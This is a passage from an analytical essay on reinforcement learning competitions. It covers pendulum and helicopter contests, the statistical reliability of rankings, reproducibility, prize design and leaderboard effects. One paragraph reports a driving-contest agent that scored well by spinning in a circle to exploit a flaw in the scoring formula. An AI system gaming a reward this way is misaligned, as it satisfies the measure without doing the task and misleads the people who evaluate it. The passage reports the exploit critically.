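where c is 1 for a successful swing-up and 0 for a failure. The five costs cᵢ measure time, energy, torque, jerkiness and speed, and the weights wᵢ put them on comparable scales. The function tanh turns each cost into a number between 0 and 1, so no single cost can dominate.

In simulation, the organisers also calculated a robustness score. They introduced errors in the robot's assumed physical properties, noise in the speed readings, noise in the motors, motors that over- or undershot their commands, delays and random pushes. Robustness was 1 minus the average failure rate across these six tests. The results for the acrobot were:

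| Entry | Simulated performance | Simulated robustness | Real successes | Real performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.03 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.34 |
| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.00 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.36 |

MC-PILCO ranked last on both simulated measures but first on the real robot. It learns a statistical model of how the machine moves and then improves its policy inside that model. In the robustness test, the organisers changed the simulated machine, and MC-PILCO could not learn a new model. Before the final, however, its team trained it on recordings from the real robot. The simulated test had measured tolerance of a wrong model, which mattered little on the robot because MC-PILCO had by then learned a good one.

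HistorySAC, by contrast, coped well with the six simulated disturbances but failed nine times out of ten on the real robot, even though its team had adjusted the simulator to match recordings from that robot. The real machine must have differed from the simulator in some important way that the six tests didn't cover well. Finding such differences is the main reason to hold a final on hardware.

AR-EAPO, an extension of PPO, did well despite training only in simulation. It came a close second on the acrobot and won the pendubot track with a score of 0.65, ahead of MC-PILCO with 0.64. Both succeeded in all ten pendubot trials. Wiebe and colleagues think AR-EAPO was robust because its training rewarded varied behaviour. The simulated pendulum kept falling and swinging up again, so the policy practised from many positions.

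The robot scores also depended on things other than the algorithms. The EvolSAC team couldn't attend the conference, so nobody adjusted the team's controller for the machine there. The organisers weighted the costs differently in simulation and on the robot, so a fall in a team's score between the stages doesn't directly measure how much performance it lost.

### Reinforcement learning against classical control

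All four finalists in 2024 used reinforcement learning, although the rules allowed any method. The 2025 edition provided a direct comparison with classical control. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (Burchard and Stark, 2025) describes an entry that used model predictive control. Such a controller uses equations of motion to plan a short sequence of motor commands, carries out the first one, measures where the robot is and plans again.

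The task had also changed. The organisers repeatedly threw the pendulum into random positions during a one-minute trial, and the score was the fraction of time its tip stayed above a line near the top. The table combines the acrobot scores from DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Simulation Results* and *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results*.

| Entry | Approach | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcadosMPC (Burchard and Stark) | Planning with equations | 0.630 | 0.755 |
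| AR-EAPO | Reinforcement learning | 0.658 | 0.616 |
| MC-PILCO | Reinforcement learning with a learned model | 0.307 | 0.566 |
| VIMPPI | Planning with equations | 0.648 | 0.364 |

Burchard and Stark's controller also won the pendubot track, as DFKI's *3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025* (2025) reports. It had been third in simulation there too, according to DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Pendubot Simulation Results*. The new task probably suited it, because a controller that replans from the robot's current position doesn't need to have practised from there. But VIMPPI also planned with equations and came last of the four acrobot entries on the robot, so planning with equations can't fully explain the win. A double pendulum is also a favourable case for classical control because a few equations describe it well. The result is therefore weak evidence about a task like Neural MMO, where nobody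 can write down equations for the opponents.

In the fourth edition, held in Bremen in August 2026, both finalists used model predictive control, so the final couldn't compare it with reinforcement learning. Entrants worked on real pendulums from the start, without being told their masses or other properties. DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* (2026) explains that the organisers had planned to use pendulums with different properties in the final, but kept the same ones after seeing how much the teams struggled in qualifying. This made the final easier but removed the test of whether a controller could adapt to an unfamiliar machine.

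A team from the University of Patras won both tracks, according to LAR's *Our lab wins both tracks of the 4th AI Olympics with RealAIGym* (2026). *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis, 2026) reports that, in the team's own tests before the final, the controller swung the acrobot up in every undisturbed run and in seven of ten runs with an added burst of torque. Friction in the real machine caused trouble even for this winning, equation-based controller, which needed a small torque at the passive joint to offset it.

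### Few trials and worn parts

Robot trials run in real time and someone has to watch for accidents, so organisers can't easily run thousands of them as they can in a simulator. In 2024 the motors normally shut off if a controller exceeded the speed limit, and a person stood by with an emergency stop. One more successful trial could have changed the 2024 acrobot result. AR-EAPO averaged about 0.43 in its eight successful trials, so a ninth at that level would have raised its overall score to about 0.39, ahead of MC-PILCO.

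A robot's joints can also loosen and its motors can warm up with use, so the last team may face a slightly different machine from the first. Organisers could check for this by running the same reference controller before and after each team. Otherwise, a small difference between two teams' results may be partly due to their running order.

Using several machines reduces the risk that a controller wins because it happens to suit the quirks of one. In 2026 the organisers ran each controller four times on each of four pendulums, for five minutes at a time, and averaged the 16 scores. Publishing the scores for each machine as well would show whether the winner did better on all four or unusually well on one.

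## How far a final ranking can be trusted and repeated

There are three ways to check the result of a final: running the same agents on new test cases to see if the order holds, rebuilding the winning agent from its code, and running the original test again. A contest can pass one of these checks and fail another, as the helicopter event did in 2009.

### The crash in the last run

The wind in each run of the 2008 event was steady. In 2009 the organisers made it change during the flight, according to

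w(t) = A · sin(ft + φ) + c.

The organisers kept the formula secret and drew a new amplitude A, frequency f, phase φ and centre c for each run. The final had 20 runs of 1,000 episodes.

The 2008 winners could no longer rely on trying ten ready-made policies, because this led to a crash in about 10% of their practice runs. Their new entry began each run by flying one episode with each of the two safest ready-made policies. It learned a model of the helicopter from those flights and used the model to evolve three more policies. It then flew one episode with each of these and kept the best of the five. A "generic" policy evolved in still air took over whenever the helicopter strayed too far from a steady hover.

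This entry did best in each of the first 19 runs. Its closest rival, from the Complutense University of Madrid, had accumulated 85% more negative reward by then. In the third episode of the last run, one of the newly evolved policies got into trouble, and the generic policy took over too late to prevent a crash. An ordinary episode lost a few hundred points, while a crash could lose up to about ten million, so this one crash outweighed the lead from 19,000 episodes and the Madrid team won.

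### What the reruns showed

The organisers revealed the test cases afterwards, so the runners-up could fly their agent again in the same 20 winds. They report that it crashed in 1% of runs, compared with 2.67% for their 2008 method. The reported 60 runs per method don't fit the 1% rate, because one crash in 60 runs is 1.67%. The actual number was probably 300, since three and eight crashes in 300 runs would give the reported rates and the team used 300 runs in a later test.

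At a crash rate of 1%, the chance of at least one crash in 20 runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so the runners-up were somewhat unlucky. But three crashes are too few to measure the rate well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the chance of at least one crash in the final could be anywhere from 4% to 44%.

The runners-up still concluded that the result was not a fluke, because their agent's average over the reruns, including crashes, was worse than the winner's average in the final. But the winner's average came from only 20 runs, and an agent that crashes in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of completing 20 without a crash. The Madrid agent had also survived the wind that made the runners-up's agent crash, which gave them another reason to think it was safer.

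The agent that is better on average can be less likely to win. If the margin in the first 19 runs was typical, the runners-up would win about four out of five repeats of this final, but they would lose the other one by a much larger margin than they usually won by.

The team traced the crash to its choice of generic policy. The organisers had supplied a baseline policy that was designed only to avoid crashing and couldn't hover consistently near the target. In practice runs, the generic policy had seemed as safe as the baseline and had earned more reward. When the baseline replaced it as the safeguard, the agent had no crashes in 300 runs and roughly matched the winner. If the crash rate had still been 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a crash would have been only 5%, so the new safeguard probably helped.

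The runners-up blamed "misleadingly easy" training cases. They may be right, but they had made only 80 practice runs with the final design, and an agent that crashes in 1% of runs has a 45% chance of completing 80 without a crash. Their 2008 method had also crashed more often in the training winds than in the test winds, so the training winds weren't easier for every agent.

### The winner that nobody could rebuild

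The runners-up also wanted to rerun the winning agent. The Madrid team gave them its training code, but the agent's behaviour also depended on network weights from an improvised training process before the contest. The team couldn't supply those weights or describe the process in enough detail to repeat it. The only evidence about the winner's safety is therefore its 20 runs without a crash, which are compatible with a true crash rate as high as 14%.

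If the organisers had retrained the agent, they would have found this problem before announcing a winner. Keeping a copy of the finished agent would have taken fewer resources and allowed the reruns, but nobody could have learned from the copy how to train another agent.

*Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss, 2022) proposes a way to verify a score without the agent. The team publishes the environment's starting configuration, including its seed, and the list of actions the agent took. Anyone can then replay the actions in the simulator and add up the rewards. For a million steps of the Atari game Pong, this reduces the record from 94 gigabytes to 8 megabytes, and the replay takes 6% of the training time.

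Checking a score by replaying the recorded actions requires a simulator that behaves identically every time. In a simulated walking robot, 5 of 100 replays came out differently because of rounding errors. A replay also can't show how the actions were produced, and they might have come from a long search on a known seed. A replay of the 2009 final would have let outsiders confirm the Madrid team's score, but not predict how the agent would do in a wind other than the 20 used in the final.

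### How many test cases separate two agents

Suppose two agents fly in the same n winds, and their scores in each wind differ by δ on average, with a standard deviation of σ_d. The number of winds needed to detect the difference is about

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · σ_d² / δ².

The first z is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, so two equal agents would appear different in 5% of finals. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of size δ four times out of five. With δ = 2 points and σ_d = 10, n is 2.8² × 100/4, or about 196. Halving the difference to one point raises n to about 785. A final with 20 winds can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more.

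Using the same winds for both agents helps because a hard wind lowers both scores. If each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the correlation between them is 0.9, σ_d falls to about 4.5 and 40 winds are enough, compared with about 390 if the scores were uncorrelated. Organisers can usually get this benefit without extra work by giving every finalist the same seeds.

The formula works poorly when rare disasters dominate the score. Distinguishing a crash rate of 1% from one of 2.67%, with the same statistical power, would take about 1,000 runs per method. The 2009 final had 20 runs and the reruns probably had 300, so neither could reliably show which of the team's two methods was safer.

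Comparing learning methods, rather than finished agents, requires training each one several times, because a single run may go unusually well. In simulations in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), detecting a difference of half a standard deviation took more than 50 training runs, while detecting a full standard deviation took close to 20. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends using more runs than the sample-size formula gives, because researchers usually estimate the standard deviation from a small pilot study and often underestimate it.

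Few contests can carry out this many training runs. The MineRL organisers trained each program once, and the Procgen organisers did so three times. *CRAX* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the order of the methods remained unclear after three runs, each with a different random seed. Averaged over its tasks, the 95% confidence interval extended 40% above and below the mean score with three runs, and 22% with five.

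### Mean, median or worst case

More test cases don't help if the organisers haven't decided what they want to measure. The winner of the 2009 final, for example, depended on how the 20 runs were summarised.

| Summary of the 20 runs | Leader |
|---|---|
| Total or mean reward | Madrid |
| Number of runs won | Runners-up, 19 to 1 |
| Median run | Almost certainly the runners-up |
| Worst run | Madrid |

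The sign test, which counts only who won each run, gives strong evidence for the runners-up. If both agents were equally likely to win each run, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 1 would occur in only about one in 25,000 finals.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) criticise researchers for comparing means and medians from a few training runs while ignoring the statistical uncertainty. They recommend, among other summaries, the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. It is more stable than the mean because a single extreme score hardly affects it. In the 2009 final, it would have excluded the crash and almost certainly made the runners-up the winners.

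That result would be reasonable in a video game, where one bad episode does no lasting harm, but perverse for a helicopter, since avoiding crashes is most of the job. A more stable summary is an improvement only if it still measures what the organisers care about. They should choose the summary before seeing any scores, for the same reason they should fix the difficulty of the final in advance.

### Bootstrapping a ranking

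Organisers can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a ranking depends on the particular test cases. They draw n cases at random with replacement from the n cases in the final, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate every score and rank the agents again. Repeating this thousands of times gives each agent a range of ranks. If an agent ranks between 2nd and 7th in 95% of the resamples, its 95% bootstrap interval is 2 to 7.

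In the 2009 final, a resample of 20 runs leaves out the crash with probability (19/20)²⁰, or 36%. The runners-up would therefore come first in about 36% of resamples and the Madrid team in almost all the others. This shows that the order is uncertain, but the reruns suggest that the runners-up would win four times in five. The bootstrap can only reuse the cases in the sample, so one crash in 20 runs becomes an estimated crash rate of 5%. If the crash hadn't happened, the runners-up would have come first in practically every resample, and the bootstrap would not have shown any risk of a crash. *How Many Random Seeds?* advises against using a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 samples, but even 20 is far too few when crashes are rare.

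In *Competitions in AI*, Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023) applied the bootstrap to 17 contest tracks in logic, planning and image recognition. The main track of a 2016 contest for logic solvers had 29 entries and 500 problems. The official winner came first in only 38% of resamples, and 16 entries came first at least once. For 36 of the 500 problems, removing that problem alone changed the order of the top three.

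Fawcett and colleagues also tested whether each solver was significantly worse than the one that won most resamples, correcting for multiple comparisons. Seventeen solvers tied for first place. The 500 problems were too few to separate them, and some may well be better than others. Other tracks gave clearer results, such as a planning track with 280 problems in which one planner won 84% of the resamples.

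The benefit of more cases depends on how close the entries are. *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024) reports on a contest in measuring lymph nodes in medical scans. It compares several ways of combining the scores, including means and medians, and finds that the ranking changed only where teams were tied.

A bootstrap over test cases also measures a different source of uncertainty from one over random seeds. The organisers of a 2020 contest in black-box optimisation, finding the best settings for a system without seeing inside it, ran each of the top 20 entries 100 times. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021) reports that this made them confident that the ranking wasn't due to a lucky seed. But they resampled the scores separately for each problem and kept the set of problems fixed, so the analysis couldn't show whether a different set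 would have produced another winner.

### How stable rankings are in reinforcement learning

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of this question. It covers offline learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. Omi, Bae and colleagues tuned ten algorithms on up to 114 data sets, using nearly a million GPU hours. They then drew random subsets of the 57 data sets for continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints, to see how often a smaller test would have had a different winner.

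| Data sets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 data sets, the figure was about 10%. These percentages are conservative because they count only subsets in which another algorithm led on two different summaries. They also understate how much a ranking would change on completely new data sets, because each subset is part of the full collection it is compared with.

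The Procgen final used 20 games, about as many as the largest subsets in the table. The chance that it ranked the wrong method first may not be 15%, since that depends on how far ahead the winner was. But organisers who choose 10 or 20 environments have a real influence on who wins even if they choose at random, and they can have much more if they choose deliberately. Among 8,000 random subsets, Omi and colleagues found one with ten data sets and another with 12, each with a different algorithm clearly ahead of the overall winner.

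The choice also matters when the environments differ in kind. Omi and colleagues grouped the data sets by the source of the recordings, such as people, trained agents or hand-written controllers. They compared the groups' rankings of algorithms using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between groups was about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. So an algorithm that ranks high on recordings of people may rank low on recordings of trained agents.

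Scores varied more between tuning settings than between training seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and data set. Most of the improvement on continuous control came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but the order of the algorithms took longer to settle. Retraining each finalist in a contest with more seeds therefore measures only the smaller source of variation. It cannot show whether another team could have got a better result from the losing algorithm.

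### Releasing the hidden test

The helicopter reruns were possible only because the organisers published their test cases. Publishing code isn't always enough to make results reproducible. Tanner, an organiser, released the code for the 2008 Tetris competition as an exact snapshot and warned that it was "a total mess". An entrant trying to reproduce the results found that some of the compiled test files were missing, and couldn't tell whether a score was the total over ten cases or their average. Seven weeks after the release, Tanner added the files and explained that scores were totals. If no organiser had still been willing to answer questions, the entrant might have had to guess.

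Once the cases are public, teams can tune their agents to them. The helicopter runners-up replaced their safeguard after studying crashes on released cases, then evaluated the new version on released cases too. The bias is probably small because they were choosing between only two safeguards. The result would be much less convincing if a team had tried a hundred changes on the same cases.

Organisers can replace the published winds with new ones from the same distribution, but they can't make the distribution secret again. In 2009 nobody outside the organising team knew that the wind followed a sine wave. The runners-up tried several guesses about the wind, and none improved their model. A later entrant could build the formula into the model, so the same test would no longer measure how an agent copes with a kind of wind its designers hadn't expected.

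Organisers can delay this by releasing only some of the cases. They can also publish every agent's score on every case, which lets outsiders bootstrap the ranking or summarise the scores differently without learning how the cases were made.

### The claim that competitions are a gold standard

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, D. Sculley and ten colleagues at Kaggle, the competition platform, make the strongest case for contests. Their subject is generative AI, such as language models trained on much of the internet. They argue that the worst problem in testing these models is leakage, where a model has had access to information about the test that it shouldn't have. They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet.

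If this is right, a published benchmark can't be both reproducible and robust against leakage. Sculley and colleagues would give up reproducibility, replacing a fixed test that anyone can repeat with a steady supply of new ones. In a competition, every team gets the new task at the same time, before it can leak. Sculley and colleagues call this "a form of real-time reproduction of results", because many independent teams attempt the same problem in parallel.

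The helicopter event supports their main point. The organisers kept the winds secret until the final, so no entrant could have prepared for the exact test. But secrecy does not reduce sampling error. The final had no known leak, yet its winner still depended on one episode out of 20,000. Even with 25 times as many test cases, the official winner of the 2016 logic contest came first in fewer than half the resamples.

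Parallel attempts at a task aren't reproduction in the usual sense either. If a hundred teams solve it, that is good evidence that it can be solved, and if many of them use the same method, that is some evidence for the method. Neither result shows that anyone could obtain the winning agent again. Only three entries completed the 2009 helicopter final, each with a different agent, and the winning agent couldn't be rebuilt even though its team shared the code.

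Sculley and colleagues also answer the objection that a deadline shuts out valuable work. They report that combining Kaggle submissions hardly ever improves on the best ones, and conclude that contests extract nearly all the available signal from the data. The helicopter contests don't fit that conclusion. The 2008 winners built a significantly better agent after the event, and the 2009 runners-up later removed what was probably their agent's main weakness by changing one component. Combining existing entries doesn't show what the teams would have built with another month.

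A simulator also makes it easier to have both robustness and reproducibility. The helicopter organisers had a secret test during the contest and a repeatable one afterwards, and they could generate new winds with little effort. Sculley and colleagues' argument is stronger for tests such as mathematics problems, where experts have to write each new question and a model may remember the old ones.

*Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) disputes the idea of a gold standard on other grounds. It argues that rigorous benchmarking takes too much computation for the research community to rely on, and that a benchmark score shouldn't be the sole evidence for an idea about algorithms. It recommends experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works, which researchers can scale to almost any amount of computing power. The helicopter team's change of safeguard was an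 experiment of this kind, and it gave a probable reason for the crash that nobody could have learned from the ranking.

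## What the rules reward: incentives of entrants and organisers

Organisers usually want to learn which methods work and why, but the prize goes to the program with the highest score. They may not learn this even from a ranking that holds up in every rerun. Most contests don't pay entrants to explain a result or to report an idea that failed, so a team can win within the rules and still teach the field very little.

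### Specialising, exploiting and cheating

In the first AI Driving Olympics, held in 2018, entrants had to steer a small robot car along a lane, first in a simulator and then in a live final. The team SAIC Moscow trained a network to estimate how well the car was aligned with the lane, and fixed the speed at its maximum. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) says that hard-coding the speed "may seem controversial", but it worked well in simulation. The specialisation was legitimate, and the team reached the final.

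The final showed how closely most entries depended on the simulator. SAIC Moscow's car covered seven tiles of road in five runs, and the winner's covered 18, including 12 in a single run. The fixed speed may not have been to blame, since most finalists struggled with the change from simulated to real roads. The organisers' lane-following program, which had worked on real robots since 2016, did badly in the simulator. Nobody had cheated, but the qualifying stage had selected for driving well in the simulator rather than on real roads.

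In the same contest, one agent exploited a flaw in the formula and scored well by spinning in a circle. Unlike a car at a fixed top speed, which is at least driving, the spinning car satisfied the formula without doing any of the task. Its designers may not have planned this, because reinforcement learning finds such loopholes by trial and error. The organisers published a visualisation of every submission, so anyone could see the trick, and they changed the formula to account for progress along the lane.

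The organisers of the 2020 MineRL contest disqualified the original winner for breaking the rules. In 2021, Kanervisto and colleagues checked the finalists' code by hand in both rounds, asked teams to explain doubtful cases and disqualified those that had broken a rule. Honest teams could also have broken one by accident, because the line between what was allowed and what wasn't was so fine. Under the 2020 rules in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, teams could reward an agent for curiosity but not for encountering a particular object. Milani and colleagues report that in 2019 entrants sent questions about the limits on domain knowledge through several channels, and no single place held a complete answer.

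Some breaches can't be detected by reading the submitted code. For example, a team could train its agent with far more computing power than the rules allowed, then submit rule-abiding code that had not produced that agent. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the plan for a related Minecraft contest, called for retraining the top entries and checking that the new agents behaved like the submitted ones. Teams under suspicion could appeal. The ranking still used the submitted agents, so an unlucky retraining would not by itself lower an honest team's score.

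In MineRL, the difference between specialising and cheating depended largely on the organisers' rules, which allowed hand-designed actions in one track and forbade them in another. The difference between specialising and exploiting a flaw doesn't depend on the rules. A specialised agent's score still provides evidence about the conditions it was built for, whereas the score of a car that spins to exploit a flaw in the formula provides evidence only about the formula.

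### Why a weaker entry can be the better bet

Prizes also influence which legitimate methods teams choose. Suppose only first place pays and the best rival will score 55. A team can enter a steady agent, whose score follows a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 2, or a risky one with mean 47 and standard deviation 10. The chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 − Φ((55 − μ)/σ),

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The steady agent has to finish 2.5 standard deviations above its mean, which happens 0.6% of the time. The risky agent needs only 0.8 standard deviations and wins 21% of the time. The team should enter the risky agent, although it is worse on average.

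A second prize can make the steady agent more profitable than the risky one. Suppose the organisers split the $10,000 into $6,000 for first place and $4,000 for second, and the next-best rival will score 48. The steady agent then earns about $3,380 on average and the risky one about $2,260. With a single $10,000 prize, they earned about $60 and $2,120.

Some entrants aim for a high rank rather than the most accurate prediction. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest on predicting college basketball games, told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

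Whether such gambling harms a contest depends on where the risk comes from. If the ten-point spread comes from luck in the test episodes, the organisers can run 25 times as many, which cuts the spread to two points and leaves the risky agent with almost no chance of winning. If it comes from doubt about whether a new idea works, more episodes won't remove it. A single large prize then has an advantage, because it gives teams a reason to try bold ideas that will probably fail. But the organisers learn from the failures only if teams report them.

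### Single and graded prizes

Contest theory studies how to divide a fixed prize sum among the ranks. In the best-known model, from *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001), each contestant knows their own ability but not that of the others, and ability determines how costly effort is. The contestant with the highest effort wins first prize, the next wins second prize, and so on. Everyone, including the losers, bears the cost of their own effort, and the designer wants to maximise total effort.

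If cost is proportional to effort, or rises more slowly than effort, the designer should put all the money into first prize. A second prize encourages middling contestants, but the strongest ease off because they lose less by missing first place. If cost rises faster than effort, several prizes may be better. When cost grows with the square of effort, for example, doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Getting more work from the strongest contestant then becomes expensive, and the same prize money may draw more from the others.

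The rising-cost case seems closer to a reinforcement learning contest, where a team makes the easy improvements early and spends the last weeks on small gains. But the model leaves out luck, so the highest effort always wins. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) adds random shocks to the results. A single prize produces the most effort when extreme shocks are very rare, and sharing the money becomes better when they are more common. The second case is meant to cover fields such as the sale of creative products, where a few successes are enormous. In a reinforcement learning contest, the nearest equivalent would be a training run that goes far better than all the others.

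The goal in both models is to maximise effort, which doesn't necessarily produce knowledge. A hundred teams tuning the same algorithm would count as a great success in either model. The theory can still help organisers who mainly want a better program, but it gives little guidance to those who want to understand why a program works.

Recent contests vary in what they pay for. In 2026, ARC Prize guaranteed $75,000 for the top scores in its ARC-AGI-3 contest, divided into $40,000, $15,000, $10,000 and two prizes of $5,000. Pokémon's AI Battle Challenge, a 2026 card-game contest, offers no money for an agent's ranking in automated matches. It pays eight teams $30,000 each for a written report, which the judges consider together with the agent's stability, deck and results. Because the eight prizes are equal, they encourage a team in ninth place to take risks to reach eighth, but not a team in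 third to take risks to finish first.

Paying for ideas is the most direct answer to the complaint that scores reward the wrong thing. In 2025, the ARC Prize gave $50,000 to the best paper and $25,000 to the top score (ARC Prize, 2025). The winning paper, by Jolicoeur-Martineau, was about reasoning with very small networks. It was not one of the five top-scoring entries, so it would have won nothing in a contest that paid only for scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that entrants submitted 90 papers, up from 47 the year before.

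Such prizes replace an objective score with somebody's judgement. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describe a contest to estimate properties of random neural networks by looking inside them. The organisation awards $10,000 and $20,000 at its own discretion to the methods that most improve its understanding, and says it is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code. But it will probably begin with the highest-scoring entries, so a good idea in a low-scoring entry may go unread.

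### What a leaderboard does to effort

A public leaderboard could make entrants work harder or lead them to give up. Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied this in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, using an experiment and data from 57 Kaggle prediction contests. The contests each offered between $1,000 and $500,000 and together drew more than 840,000 submissions from about 51,000 teams.

Teams that fell behind were more likely to stop. For each additional standard deviation between a team's score and the leader's, the chance that a submission was the team's last rose by 2.8 percentage points. The effect almost disappeared among teams that finished in the top quarter, so a leaderboard seems mainly to discourage teams that are unlikely to win.

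Every contest in the data had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall used a model to estimate what would have happened without one. After each submission, a player in the model decides whether the expected gain justifies another attempt, and quits if it doesn't. Players without a leaderboard can't see how far behind they are, so they stop when their own scores seem good enough. In the model, leaderboards increased submissions by 21% on average and the top score by 1.7%. Most of the additional submissions came from strong players, who would often have stopped too early without a leaderboard. In about a fifth of the contests, however, the leaderboard lowered the top score.

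For their experiment, Lemus and Marshall randomly assigned 220 students to 44 contests of five people. Everyone had ten days to solve the same simple problem, estimating a function from sample points, for a $50 gift card. Half the contests had a leaderboard. Leaderboards had no clear effect on entry, with an average of 3.5 students taking part in contests that had one and 3.2 in those that didn't. But contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with eight in the others, and their top scores were significantly higher.

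The difference in submissions is far larger than in the model, probably because students without a leaderboard received no feedback, not even their own scores. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing rivals' scores from the effect of seeing one's own. In reinforcement learning, entrants with a simulator can score their own agents, so a leaderboard should matter less to them than it did to the students.

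Later theory suggests that organisers could improve on a leaderboard that runs from start to finish. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) find that a designer who wants maximum effort should hide results at first, then announce successes as soon as they happen. Prizes should work like a raffle in which earlier success earns more tickets. But their model treats success as all-or-nothing, whereas reinforcement learning agents usually improve gradually. A raffle would also be hard to reconcile with laws that require contests to be games of skill.

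*Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) proposes prizes that depend on what has happened during the contest, and reports that these improved results in both a model and a randomised trial. ARC Prize's milestone prizes apply a similar but simpler idea, paying out $37,500 at the end of June and the same amount at the end of September.

### Secrecy, engineering and experience

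To receive a milestone prize, a team has to publish its solution while the contest is still running. Rivals can then copy it, which the leading teams in the 2020 power-grid contest seem to have wanted to avoid. When teams keep their work secret, many may spend weeks on an approach that others already know doesn't work. But early sharing makes copying easier, and the more entrants copy, the fewer independent successes a contest can offer as evidence for a method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) invites newcomers to start by copying a template or a winning entry, and two of the three winners in June had built on the same official template.

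Other contests require publication only at the end, when publishing no longer puts a team's place at risk. In Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, the top ten teams have to publish their code to appear in the final ranking. Every team that submits an entry becomes a co-author of the paper about the contest, which also rewards people who don't expect to win.

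Critics often say that winning entries are mostly engineering, and NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026) describes an entry that supports their view. The entry won a contest to predict which customers would leave. It came out of 850 experiments, and NVIDIA reports that it combined 150 models. Combining models usually raises a score a little because their errors partly cancel out, so entrants have a reason to keep adding models even when they learn nothing from them.

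Engineering can be a contribution in itself, however. For ARC Prize 2026, Frieder had to run a 176-billion-parameter language model and many simultaneous agent sessions on a single graphics processor. Frieder removed parts of the model, stored other parts at three bits per number, and then trained the model to recover some of the lost accuracy. This work is useful to anyone who wants to run a large model on limited hardware, and the contest's strict limits gave entrants more reason to do it. Limits on memory and time also discourage entrants from adding models, since all of them have to fit.

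Returning teams have an advantage in repeated contests. ARC Prize calls Tufa Labs' June entry a spiritual successor to the agent that won its 2025 preview, although the two use different methods. In Lemus and Marshall's data on 57 contests, 42% of the people in competitive teams had entered more than one contest, compared with 29% of all entrants. These figures don't show how much people learned from taking part, because good entrants may be more likely to return. A research field is supposed to accumulate knowledge, so what returning teams learn is a problem only when it is about the contest itself. Organisers can make that knowledge less useful by changing the task, as the helicopter organisers did when they changed the wind in 2009.

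The advantage of having more money is harder to remove. The organisers of the AI Driving Olympics wanted to favour programs that could run on a cheap computer, but they had no working limits on computing power, so programs that needed more of it had the advantage. The Pokémon contest gives each finalist $3,000 of cloud credit, but only after the first round has eliminated everyone else. Under ML Marathon's *Code of Conduct & Rules*, for a 2026 contest at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, every participant gets roughly $50 of credit at the start. This guarantees everyone a minimum but doesn't stop anyone from spending more.

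### What organisers stand to gain

Organisers need sponsors, enough entrants to justify the work and, ideally, a success they can show people. The 2018 driving final lasted an hour and a half, took a whole day and many volunteers to set up, and had spectators squeezing rubber ducks instead of clapping. Amazon and the car-technology company Aptiv sponsored it, and the finalists won Amazon cloud credits and a ride in one of Aptiv's self-driving cars. The simulated evaluation used 20 episodes on a single map, which the organisers judged too few for statistical significance. A few hundred more episodes would have improved the ranking without making the event more interesting to watch.

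Staging a competition as a show can be useful. A final on real robots exposed the weakness of the simulated round to everybody in the room, and without sponsors there might have been no contest. The conflict of interest is more serious when organisers write the only account of their own event, because they choose which comparison to emphasise and a contest in which little worked is harder to fund again. The organisers of the driving competition, however, published a long list of their own mistakes.

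Many organisers also reserve the right to change almost anything. PokéAgent Challenge's *Official Competition Rules* (2025) let the organisers alter the rules, metrics and prizes "at any time, without prior notice", and disqualify a team after announcing the results. An entrant could reasonably ask what such rules guarantee. The best defence of this power is that nobody can foresee every flaw, and organisers who couldn't change the rules would have had to reward the spinning car. That justifies letting organisers repair flaws, with a public record of each change, but it doesn't justify changing prizes without notice.

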